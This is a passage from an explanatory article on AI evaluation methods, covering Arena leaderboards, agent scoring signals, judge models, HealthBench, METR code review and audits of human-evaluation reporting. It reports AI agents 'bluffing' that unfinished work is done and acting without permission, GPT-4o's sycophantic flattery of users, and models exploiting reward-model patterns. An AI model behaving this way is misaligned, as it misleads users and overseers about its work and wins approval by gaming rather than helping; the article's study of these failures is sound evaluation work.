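These results are impressive because a 10-point gap means the better model wins only 51.4% of votes. By Lee's formula, detecting a difference that small from direct comparisons would take about 12,700 votes. However, if the 90% figure includes the pairs more than 15 points apart, all of which were correct, accuracy for pairs 10 to 15 points apart could be considerably lower.

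The gaps readers care about most are often even smaller. In May 2026, 50 points separated Arena's first and fiftieth models, or about one point per place. AutoEval can show whether a new model belongs in that group, but not whether it is first or sixth. The range of possible ranks that Arena now shows beside each position is more useful here than the position itself. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models before a full evaluation, which seems the right use.

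Training a model on the same votes as the reward model behind AutoEval creates a further risk, because the model might learn to exploit patterns that the reward model also overvalues. In October, Arena reported using five million of its own preference votes to improve image generators, one of which reached second place on the live leaderboard. That generator did improve by the standard of the leaderboard, where people cast the votes, but an AutoEval score would be weaker evidence of improvement.

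### Agent Arena: from user reactions to treatment effects

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a command line. Comparing two agents side by side is awkward when one session can last hundreds of turns, so Agent Arena gives each user a single agent and measures how the session goes. Agent Arena went live on 4 June 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

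Arena chooses the underlying model at random for each session. This makes the models' users and tasks alike on average, so a difference in results is probably due to the model. For each signal, Arena estimates a *treatment effect*:

effect of model m = average outcome with model m − average outcome across all models

Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. The average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. A model's headline score, *net improvement*, is the unweighted average of its effects on all the signals. A model with effects of +8, +4, +2 and −2 scores +3.

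At launch there were five signals: whether users marked a task as successful, whether they praised the agent more often than they complained, whether it acted on their corrections, how quickly it recovered from command-line errors, and whether it tried to use tools that do not exist. Arena changed three of the five during the autumn.

*Steerability* changed on 30 September. The old version measured only what happened after a user corrected the model, so avoiding mistakes did not raise the score. Suppose model X needs 20 corrections in 100 turns and fixes 18 of the mistakes, while model Y needs two corrections and fixes one. The old version would give X 90% and Y 50%, although most people would rather work with Y. The new version counts every turn that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections lower the score more than a single one does.

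On 12 October, Arena replaced its error recovery signal with *Bash Reliability*, named after Bash, a common command-line program. The old signal left out sessions without errors. Its simple rules also counted empty search results as failures and missed real errors when the model had chained several commands together. Arena now uses a judge model to determine whether each failure was the agent's fault, and scores the number of failures per command.

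On 18 November, Arena dropped the signal for non-existent tools, because the best models now rarely make that mistake. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reproduces Arena's announcements, records this change along with a new name for the success signal. The four current signals, as Arena lists them on its help page, have equal weight:

| Signal | What it measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
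| Task Completion | How often users confirm that a task is done | Approve and disapprove buttons |
| Praise vs Complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints | Users' messages |
| Steerability | How often users need to correct the model, and whether it responds well | Users' messages |
| Bash Reliability | How rarely the model causes a command to fail | A judge model's reading of the commands |

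Dropping a signal changes the score even if no model behaves differently. If a model has effects of +8, +4, +2 and +6 on four signals and 0 on the fifth, dropping the fifth raises its average from +4 to +5. Because the signals are weighted equally, the change also moved weight from machine evidence to users' reactions, which supplied three of the five signals at launch (60% of the weight) and now supply three of four (75%). Nothing in the announcement suggests that Arena wanted this shift.

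Signals with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the ranking. If models differ by 20 points on Task Completion and by two points on Bash Reliability, Task Completion will largely decide the ranking. An evaluator who wants them to matter equally has to divide each signal by its spread before combining them, but that can magnify trivial differences.

Another November change addressed a problem with comparing each model to the average. If a fourth model with a 40% completion rate joins the three in the earlier example, the average falls to 55% and the other three scores each rise by five points. According to Releasebot, Arena now anchors scores to a fixed set of established models, so that adding a model doesn't change the others' scores. Arena's help page, updated the same day, still describes a comparison with the average model.

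### Where randomisation stops helping

Random assignment makes whole groups of sessions comparable, but not necessarily the subsets in which users choose to click a button. Suppose models A and B each handle 1,000 tasks. A succeeds on 600 and B on 500, and 30% of satisfied users click "approve" for either model. Of A's dissatisfied users, 10% click "disapprove". Only 5% of B's do, because B annoys people so much that most of them leave without clicking. A gets 180 approvals and 40 disapprovals, an approval rate of 82%. B gets 150 and 25, a rate of 86%, so B appears better. Unless Arena corrects for missing clicks, differences in who responds could bias the Task Completion signal.

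The service can also switch models partway through a session if a reply seems likely to fail. This helps users, but it could hide failures that should count in the original model's score.

Users also miss some of an agent's failures. Arena found cases of what it calls "bluffing", where an agent presents incomplete work as finished. A user who doesn't notice may click "approve", so the failure counts as a success. In October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index for three problems: acting without permission, attributing to users decisions they never made, and claiming that incomplete work is finished.

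The original index relied on users' objections to identify failures. According to Releasebot, since 17 November judge models from several companies have read every sampled session in full, and Arena counts a failure only if most of them agree. Measured failure rates rose for most models, which suggests that users had been missing problems. Broader coverage explains only part of the rise, though, because Arena clarified its definitions at the same time and now counts some borderline cases that it used to excuse.

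### Learning the weights from human ratings

Arena chose its weights by judgement. An evaluator can instead learn them from data, by finding the mix of metrics that best predicts human ratings. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this. A language model first writes about 17 graders for the task, such as one that checks whether a product description has the right tone. The tool then picks the 30 metrics that seem most relevant from these graders and a library of 48 existing metrics, and runs them on outputs that people have rated.

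A method called *partial least squares* sets the weights. After putting all the metrics on a common scale, it gives each a weight proportional to its correlation with the human ratings. The tool keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits them again, and removes any generated grader whose weight is negative. For product descriptions, the five final weights ranged from 15% to 26%.

Ordinary regression would be unstable with 30 metrics and fewer than 100 ratings, especially when many metrics overlap. Partial least squares handles this, but it can count the same quality twice. For example, if two nearly identical tone graders each have a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings and an accuracy grader has 0.3, tone gets 73% of the total weight because two graders measure it.

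Ryan and colleagues compared the tool with a single judge model on five tasks, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a metric puts every pair of outputs in the same order as people do and 0 if it does no better than chance. These are the results with the language model Qwen3-32B:

| Task | Single judge model | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.34 |
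| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code suggestions | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The largest gain was on code suggestions, but a tau of 0.15 is still low, and the best existing metric alone reached 0.14. On product descriptions, a tau of 0.38 means the metric orders 69% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties, compared with 64% for a tau of 0.27. But that dataset has only 100 items, and the published intervals reflect variation between repeated runs more than the uncertainty from having few test items. On travel plans, the tool did slightly worse than chance when it used GPT-4o-mini instead.

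About 80 ratings were enough for most of the benefit. With fewer, the weights varied a lot from sample to sample, and irrelevant metrics sometimes matched the ratings by chance. Metrics built with one language model worked less well with another, so an evaluator who upgrades the model should learn the weights again.

A more basic limitation of learned weights is that they reproduce whatever the raters valued, including what they overlooked. Arena added fact-checks because votes reflect accuracy poorly. If it had learned the weights by predicting votes, factuality would have received a small weight because of that weak correlation, and the ranking would have changed very little. Learning weights works well when the human rating is the target and the metrics are cheaper substitutes for it, but when a metric measures something raters can't see, someone has to choose its weight.

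### Minimum thresholds

A weighted average lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable for tone and length, but less so for safety, since few people would accept dangerous medical advice because it was well written. A *minimum threshold* prevents this trade-off by requiring the system to reach a set level on one measure before its other scores count.

NVIDIA's software for testing AI systems uses a strict version. The composite counts a pass rate as a pass only if it is exactly 1.0, so a system that meets 19 of 20 requirements gets no more credit than one that meets none. The rule suits tasks where one mistake spoils the result, such as bank transfers, where the money could go to the wrong account, but it gets harsher as the number of requirements grows. A system that meets each requirement 99% of the time, independently of the others, will pass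 82% of tasks with 20 requirements and only 37% of tasks with 100.

Thresholds also exaggerate small differences near the cut-off. Suppose a leaderboard admits only models whose claims are at least 90% true, and tests each model on 200 claims. A model whose underlying rate is 91% will score below 90% more than a quarter of the time, and a slightly worse model may be admitted by luck. The evaluator can reduce this problem by checking more claims, or by excluding a model only when its whole confidence interval lies below the threshold.

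Minimum thresholds work best for a few serious failures that the evaluator can measure well. For everything above the threshold, a weighted score or a plain preference ranking keeps more information.

### Leaving the scores separate

Evaluators can also keep scores separate instead of merging them. Arena keeps its Alignment Index apart from the main agent ranking, and the November update added separate indexes for work, coding, chat, task outcomes, tool use and steering. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first by 107 points, based on about a million sessions. A separate coding score is more useful to someone choosing a coding agent than an average that includes casual conversation.

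Cost is another measure that Arena leaves unmerged. In August, Arena (2026) showed each model's net improvement beside its typical cost per task:

| Model | Net improvement | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | +12.19% | $1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | +12.01% | $2.18 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | +7.61% | $0.38 |
| GLM 5.2 (Max) | +6.74% | $0.21 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) | +4.28% | $0.04 |

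On these figures, Opus 5 did slightly better than Fable 5 for less money, so a buyer who cares only about performance and cost has no reason to choose Fable 5. The difference in performance may be noise, but the difference in cost still favours Opus 5. None of the other four models is both better and cheaper than another, so the choice depends on how much the buyer would pay for better performance. Opus 5 is the best of the five for a buyer who would pay an extra dollar per task for one point of improvement, while GLM 5.2 is the best for a buyer who would want ten points for that dollar.

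A merged score would have to assume one such exchange rate for everyone. Separate scores avoid this, but readers must then weigh them themselves, and a company can advertise whichever one it leads. Separate scores work best when there are only a few and readers' needs differ widely.

### Who should set the weights?

Arena sets the factuality weight at 25%, and visitors to the leaderboard cannot change it, although the method would allow this. Arena chose this weight to keep inaccurate models from scoring highly while still respecting users' preferences. That aim is sensible, but it is not a reason to choose 25% over 20% or 35%.

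A higher weight tends to help OpenAI and hurt Anthropic and Google. Constantin reports that Arena earns its revenue from paid evaluations, so changing the weight could help some of its customers and hurt others. That is a good reason to set the weights before seeing which models gain, though it is not evidence that Arena has favoured anyone.

A weight can be restated as a trade. In the two-system example, a 25% weight on factuality means that a three-point gain in the factual result makes up for a one-point loss in the share of votes. At 50%, a one-point gain is enough. People who would struggle to choose between 25% and 40% can more easily say whether they would accept such a trade for a particular use.

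The weight given to factuality should depend on whom a mistake would harm. A user who is brainstorming may reasonably give it almost no weight, but a false claim in answer to a legal question could lose someone a case, and Arena found models least accurate in law and government. A hospital or law firm should therefore set its own weight, with advice from the professionals who would have to deal with the errors, instead of adopting a default meant for the general public.

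A public leaderboard has no single group of users to consult, so it needs a default weight. Letting readers change the weight would be better than asking them to trust one figure, and Arena's launch article already plots each model's score at different weights. If a leaderboard can show only one ranking, it should also give the weight at which the leader changes. In the worked example, A leads when factuality is weighted below 40% and B leads when it is weighted above 40%, so readers can choose a model based on how much weight they would give factuality.

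## Which judgements should people make, which machines, and what if they disagree?

A composite score resolves conflicting judgements by arithmetic. Evaluators who instead divide the work between people and machines have to decide who makes each judgement and what to do when a person and a machine disagree. People can write criteria for a model to apply, or judge the cases a judge model is unsure about. A model can also mark likely errors before people rate outputs, or automated tests can screen outputs before people review them.

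### People write the criteria and a model applies them

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, grades AI replies to 5,000 health conversations. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, each worth positive or negative points, and GPT-4.1 decides which ones a reply meets. For example, a reply about a child's fever might earn 10 points for listing the signs that need urgent care and 5 for asking the child's age, but lose 6 for recommending aspirin. A reply that lists the signs and recommends aspirin without asking the child's age would get 4 of the 15 available points, or 27%.

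The physicians do this work once, and the grader can then apply their criteria to any number of new models. To check the grader, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' using *macro F1*. For each label, "met" or "not met", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × (times both give the label) / (times physicians give it + times the grader gives it)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Like Youden's J, it is low when a grader passes everything. If physicians mark 70 of 100 criteria as met, a grader that marks all 100 as met has a macro F1 of 0.41.

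GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, close to the agreement between physicians. That is a modest standard, because physicians agreed with each other only 55–75% of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports this range and describes the 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians used in this check.

Later comparisons of model graders with physicians have had mixed results. *MeditronFO* (2026) measured a macro F1 of 0.698 for a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians. But on 52 of the same cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, measured 0.667–0.674 for model graders and 0.728 for physicians. It also had two physicians apply its criteria to 78 cases. Their scores for a case differed by 24 percentage points on average, so the score of any single reply is unreliable.

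The physicians' labels cover only *consensus criteria*, which are general requirements that several physicians had agreed on. A grader that does well on these may do worse on the criteria written for individual conversations. *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria, and no single adjustment could make the two graders' scores comparable.

A fixed list of criteria also can't penalise an error that no criterion mentions. To expose such gaps, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted false statements into medical answers and graded the original and altered versions against the same criteria.

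Giving a model explicit criteria seems to work better than asking it for an overall grade. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a grader with criteria had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a judge model without them. The reported p-values imply only about 50 cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Software generated the criteria and physicians only checked them, so some of the benefit may come from having criteria, whoever writes them.

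People may not know their criteria until they start grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several possible graders for each, and asks the user to grade some outputs. It keeps the graders that best match the user's grades. In a small qualitative study, users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria, an effect the paper calls *criteria drift*. Someone grading customer-service replies might begin with politeness and accuracy, then notice after 30 replies that several promise refunds the company doesn't offer. The first 30 grades don't account for that problem, so they measure something different from the later ones.

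The remedy is to grade a pilot batch, revise the criteria, freeze them and grade the pilot batch again. New systems will make new kinds of mistakes, so even frozen criteria need occasional revision. Because a model does the grading, an evaluator who has saved the older systems' outputs can regrade them under the new criteria with little effort.

### The judge model keeps the clear cases

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let a judge model decide only the pairs on which it is confident enough. The evaluator sets a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the method looks for a confidence threshold λ that satisfies

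P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 85%

The guarantee is that the chosen threshold will meet the target with 90% probability. The evaluator finds it as follows:

1. Collect human votes on a random set of pairs (500 in the main tests) and run the judge on them.
2. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance.
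4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds 15%.

Suppose 200 pairs clear a high threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 13%, so the evaluator can try a lower threshold. Now 300 pairs clear it, and the judge disagrees with people on 39. The observed rate is 13%, but the upper limit is about 16%, so the evaluator keeps the higher threshold.

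To estimate confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with different examples of human choices, and average the results. They also save money by starting with a cheap judge and passing doubtful pairs to stronger ones. If even the strongest is unsure, the pair gets no verdict:

| Data | Target agreement | Pairs judged | Pairs left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 80% | 79.1% | 20.9% |
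| Arena votes | 85% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 44.3% |

In the last two rows, the method met its target in about 91% of 1,000 random trials, consistent with its guarantee. Calibrating against human votes is essential. Without that step, GPT-4 judged every Arena pair on which its estimated confidence was at least 85%, and it met the 85% target in only 0.1% of trials.

Jung and colleagues leave the remaining pairs undecided, but an evaluator could send them to people. With the 85% target and 10,000 new pairs, people would judge about 3,680 of them, plus the 500 pairs for calibration. With 1,000 new pairs, people would judge about 868 in total, which is not much less work than judging all 1,000.

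People would also get the harder pairs. On average, 90% of raters chose the majority option on pairs that the judges decided, and 82% did on those left over. A single vote is therefore less dependable on the pairs that people receive. Collecting three votes on each of the 3,680 pairs left over would take 11,040 votes, compared with 10,000 for a single vote on every original pair.

People also shouldn't review only the doubtful cases. If a judge is confident about 800 of 1,000 items and wrong on 5% of them, and unsure about the other 200 and wrong on 30%, reviewing only the doubtful items would correct 60 errors but miss 40, which might all favour the same system. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* recommends drawing a random sample at every confidence level and weighting each level by its size. In its test with 200 human labels, the typical error of the estimated success rate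 was 2.5 percentage points when larger levels got proportionally more labels, and 4.6 when every level got the same number. An evaluator can also use such a sample to correct the judge's average with PPI.

### A model marks errors before people rate

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) asked professional translators to rate English-to-German translations with AI help and compared the results with unassisted ratings. For the assisted ratings, GPT-4 first highlighted suspected errors. The translators could remove, change or add marks, and then scored each segment (about 18 words) from 0 to 100 themselves.

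| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two translators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Planted errors that translators marked | 56% | 71% |
| Planted errors that lowered the score | 86% | 76% |

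The whole job was 10% faster with assistance. Time per error fell by more than half, but only because the assisted segments had over three times as many marks.

The marks clearly influenced the translators. GPT-4 alone marked 1.51 errors per segment, and the assisted translators' total was much closer to this than to the unassisted translators' total. People working alone may miss errors, or people with help may accept doubtful ones. The assisted scores matched a separate set of expert annotations better than the unassisted scores did, which supports the first explanation. The higher agreement between assisted translators is weaker evidence, because they all saw the same marks.

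Zouhar and colleagues corrupted some translations and deliberately left the new errors unmarked. Assisted translators found more of these errors than unassisted ones, but were less likely to score the corrupted version below the original. They also became warier of the machine's marks after meeting such an error, accepting 73% in the next document compared with 84% in the one before.

A five-point drop in every system's score wouldn't change their order, but bias towards some systems could. The assisted ratings put a translation system built on GPT-4 first, which Zouhar and colleagues take as a sign of bias towards systems that share a model with the error marker. They suggest using two different models to mark errors. An evaluator can also hide the marks on a random share of each system's segments and compare scores with and without them. If the marks lower one system's scores by two points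 and another's by seven, someone should check whether the extra errors are real.

Skipping segments would have saved more than marking them. GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of segments, and translators added none in 88% of those. Giving every segment in that 24% a perfect score without human review would have saved nearly a quarter of the budget and reversed the order of only one pair of systems.

### Tests screen outputs before people review them

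Automated tests can reject broken code before anyone reviews it. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. In all four passing attempts, the tests Claude wrote were inadequate. Three also had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. METR roughly estimated that each passing attempt needed another 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task.

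That sample was tiny, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR's follow-up study in March 2026 used project maintainers and covered 95 tasks and five models. Even after adjustment for how often maintainers accept human-written code, the acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the test score. Maintainers rejected some changes only for poor style, and others because they broke existing code or failed to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by tests, but about eight minutes when judged by maintainers.

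In these tests, the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR's *Notes* list no later comparison up to mid-November 2026.

METR did not tell maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code, and there is good reason to hide this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation if it had passed automated checks. For documentation updates, 85% were willing if a person had written the change and 67% if an AI had. That caution may be sensible in daily work, but in an evaluation it would lead reviewers to mark AI code down for its origin as well as its faults.

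When tests screen code before review, reviewers never see good code that the tests reject. METR had maintainers look at rejected code for 27 tasks and found valid code for only one. Because the tasks were few and not chosen at random, the true rate could be nearly one in five. Reviewers should therefore see the code that passes and a random sample of the code that fails.

Human review of every new model is expensive, so some benchmarks turn software maintainers' standards into reusable checks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 coding tasks built with more than 20 maintainers, at about 40 hours per task. Each task has blocking criteria, which code must meet for a maintainer to accept it, and code that fails any of them scores zero. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, says its benchmark has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier coding benchmark.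 Artificial Analysis now gives FrontierCode 2.0 a 15% weight in its Intelligence Index, with tests and a judge model applying the criteria. The criteria still reflect the maintainers' judgement, but the judge model needs to be checked against it, as HealthBench's grader does.

### Conflicting signals: the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the automated evaluations generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none named the problem as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

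OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The A/B test with users was not fully independent of the update's training, which had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test counted the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well on both. The testers applied a different standard, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy.

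OpenAI said afterwards that problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

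OpenAI calls the launch the wrong decision, but this doesn't mean testers' hunches should always prevail. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If five testers each independently objected to 10% of harmless updates, 41% of such updates would draw at least one objection. A hunch is a better reason to investigate a release than to cancel it. Here, staff could have written conversations in which a user proposes something unwise, then asked raters to compare the old and new models' replies without knowing which was which.

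### A procedure for disagreements

When a person and a machine disagree, the evaluator should look for a fault in the evaluation before deciding who is right:

1. Check the item. The task may be impossible or ambiguous. OpenAI found that in coding benchmarks built from open-source projects, the problem description and the tests do not always match. The evaluator should repair or remove such an item for every system, not just the one that failed.
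2. Check the instructions. The person and the machine may have answered different questions. METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, so a rejection for that reason would be a misunderstanding and not a verdict on the code.
3. Check the metric. It may not measure what the person objected to, as with GPT-4o's evaluations and sycophancy.
4. If the disagreement remains, apply a rule chosen before the results came in.

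Evaluators should put some items on which the person and the machine agreed through the same checks as disagreements, and the checker shouldn't know which verdict came from the machine. Suppose a judge model and a rater agree on 80 of 100 items. The evaluator rechecks only the other 20 and changes eight of the rater's labels to match the judge's. Agreement rises to 88%, but the judge is no better than before, and any errors the two share among the first 80 remain uncorrected.

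The rule in step 4 should depend on what the evaluation is for:

| Question | What should prevail |
|---|---|
| Does the code do what the task asks? | The tests, once a reviewer has confirmed that they match the task |
| Would the project accept the code? | The maintainer's decision |
| Is a claim true? | The best available source, whoever found it |
| Which reply do users like? | Users' votes |
| Is an update fit for release? | No single signal; a serious warning pauses the release until someone investigates |

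An organisation that decides which signal to trust only after seeing the results can find a reason to choose whichever one favours the outcome it wants. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have set a rule beforehand that if two testers independently reported odd behaviour, the release would wait three days for a blind comparison. The faulty version was fully live for about that long before OpenAI began to withdraw it.

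## What should a report record about its evaluators, and what do reports record?

Readers can tell whether an organisation chose its rules in advance only if it wrote them down. An *evaluator record* documents who or what made the judgements, how the organisers recruited, trained and paid the raters, and how they combined the judgements into a result. Two 2026 audits measured how much of this information research papers contain. Both cover computational linguistics conferences, so neither is evidence about the reports AI companies publish with new models.

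### Two audits of published papers

Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2018 to 2025 for 34 phrases such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each annotation task. An annotation task is one set of instructions that people applied to one set of items. This produced records of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers. People rated a model's outputs in some tasks and labelled data to build a dataset in others.

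Mei and colleagues had people read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 and check each against 20 criteria. The readers gave credit for any information on a criterion, however little.

| Detail | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, share of tasks | Mei and colleagues, share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Where the raters came from | 90% | 35% |
| Number of items | 86% | 85% |
| Number of raters | 63% | 77% |
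| Instructions to raters | 34% | 52% |
| Pay | 56% | 29% |
| Agreement between raters | 40% | 46% |

The largest differences come mainly from definitions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues accepted a broad description such as "students" or "the authors" as a source of raters, while Mei and colleagues looked for a recruitment platform. The 56% for pay includes tasks that a paper's own authors did, which counted as unpaid. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had the stricter test for instructions, requiring enough detail for someone else to repeat the task.

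Papers report the size of an evaluation more often than they give evidence that the raters were suitable. They mentioned rater training for only 18.7% of tasks, and the raters' proficiency in the language they were judging for 24.0%. Papers reported the raters' level of expertise more often, for 78% of tasks, excluding the 1,061 that the model classed as needing no special knowledge. Including those tasks raises the figure to 86.5%.

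The median paper in Mei and colleagues' sample met 7 of the 20 criteria, and only five papers met more than 13. The researchers expected most studies to meet 15 or 16, since some criteria do not apply to every study. Only 11% of the papers mentioned an ethics review, 18% discussed the limitations of their human evaluation, and fewer than 10% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human ratings. None used a power analysis.

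Some of these criteria don't separate what researchers did from what they reported. For example, only 6% of papers described removing any ratings. In the other 94%, some researchers removed none and others removed some without mentioning it. Readers can't tell which happened unless researchers write "none" when they removed no ratings.

The same problem affects disagreements between raters. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 82 papers (about 30%) gave a method for handling them:

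| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 |
| Average | 20 |
| Discussion to consensus | 14 |
| Choosing one of the ratings | 4 |
| Other | 13 |

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no such method for 77% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 76% in 2022–2025. Majority vote was again the most common method, at 14% and then 12%, while discussion to consensus rose from 3% to 5.5%. But their "none" category includes tasks with one rater per item, where there was nothing to resolve, and tasks where researchers averaged the scores. The share of papers that omitted a rule they should have stated is therefore lower than 76%, though neither audit shows by how much.

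Both audits also contain reading errors. Gemini's answers matched the final human labels 80% of the time overall, but only 59% of the time on recruitment and 53% on expertise. A match required the exact category, so the model may have been better at detecting whether a paper gave any information at all. The keyword search favoured papers that mention their human raters prominently, so the reporting rates are probably too high for the field as a whole. In Mei and colleagues' audit, one person read each paper and recorded only the first human evaluation in it, although a lead researcher rechecked 105 papers. On a test set of five papers, the readers matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, a kappa of 0.51. These errors make small differences between percentages unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain a median of 7 out of 20.

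### Model evaluations and the 2022 checklist

Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details the paper reported. Throughout the period, papers that built datasets scored higher than papers that evaluated models, which more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality checks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that some authors rate their own systems without saying so, which would be a serious omission because those ratings often support the paper's main claim.

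Reporting of pay improved considerably:

| What the paper stated about pay | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Paid, with an amount | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Paid, without an amount | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Unpaid | 9.0% | 15.3% |

The share of tasks with usable instructions also doubled, from 20% to 40%, but the share for which papers gave the number of raters per item fell from 69% in the earlier period to 63% in the later one.

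The dividing year matters because the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs these conferences, began using a checklist for authors in 2022. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* announced it as part of the submission process for that year's North American conference. Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted a trend to the scores from before the checklist and compared later scores with it. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, took a modest step up in 2022, and then rose more slowly, so there is no evidence that the checklist caused a substantial jump.

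The checklist may still have helped. Four years of data are a weak basis for predicting the next four, and a rising score has to slow at some point because it cannot exceed 100%. Another large conference, NeurIPS, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. The ACL and NAACL conferences also started well behind a third, EMNLP, and caught up with it, which may mean the checklist helped set a common standard. The growing number of model evaluations does not explain the levelling off well, because scores for dataset papers levelled off too.

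A more basic weakness is that authors complete the checklist themselves and, as Mei and colleagues point out, reviewers rarely check the answers. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that organisers would publish each accepted paper's completed checklist with the paper, starting with that conference. Readers can now check some of the answers themselves, for example by looking in Section 3 when an author answers that it describes how raters were paid. The audits were done too early to show whether publishing the checklists improves reporting.

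### Existing templates

Researchers who want to write a fuller record can choose from several templates. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) is for describing a collection of language data. It has separate sections for the people whose language is in the data and the people who labelled it, which matters when, say, students in London label posts by teenagers in Lagos. It has no separate section on how to combine several people's labels.

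*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides questions for each stage of building a crowdsourced dataset, from wording the task to maintaining the data after release. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the current version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a long online form for experiments in which people judge a system's outputs. The ACL checklist is much shorter, and ACL says authors may answer "No" to a question if they justify it.

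| | CrowdWorkSheets | HEDS 3.0 | ACL checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' background | Group statistics, and whether background may have affected the labels | Expertise, links to the researchers, any other known traits | Participants' characteristics |
| Pay | Amount, and any pay standard | Whether raters received money, another reward or nothing | How researchers paid raters, and whether the pay was adequate |
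| Aggregation | How individual answers relate to the final labels | Method for each criterion | No specific question |
| Disagreement | Patterns and possible sources | Agreement between raters, and of each rater with themselves | No specific question |
| Ethics and privacy | Risks to raters, withdrawal of data | Ethics approval, personal and sensitive data | Consent and ethics approval |

For a human evaluation, HEDS is the best starting point. Researchers have to complete its section on quality criteria separately for fluency, accuracy and anything else the raters judged, so they cannot report good agreement on one and leave out poor agreement on another. It also has questions on whether the researchers knew the raters beforehand and whether any researcher was a rater, which would expose the practice that Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect. Its main gap is that it records whether raters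 were paid but not how much.

Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the experiment and submitting it as part of a *preregistration*, a dated public plan. Readers can then tell which rules were set before the results came in. Researchers can update the form later if, for example, a rater drops out. Belz and Thomson accept that the form takes time, especially at first, but argue that the benefits far outweigh this.

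HEDS and CrowdWorkSheets cover only human judgements, so a mixed evaluation needs extra entries for its judge model. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call for reporting standards that would include:

- the exact model and version
- the prompts and decision rules
- how much of a long document the model received
- the settings that control randomness in its answers
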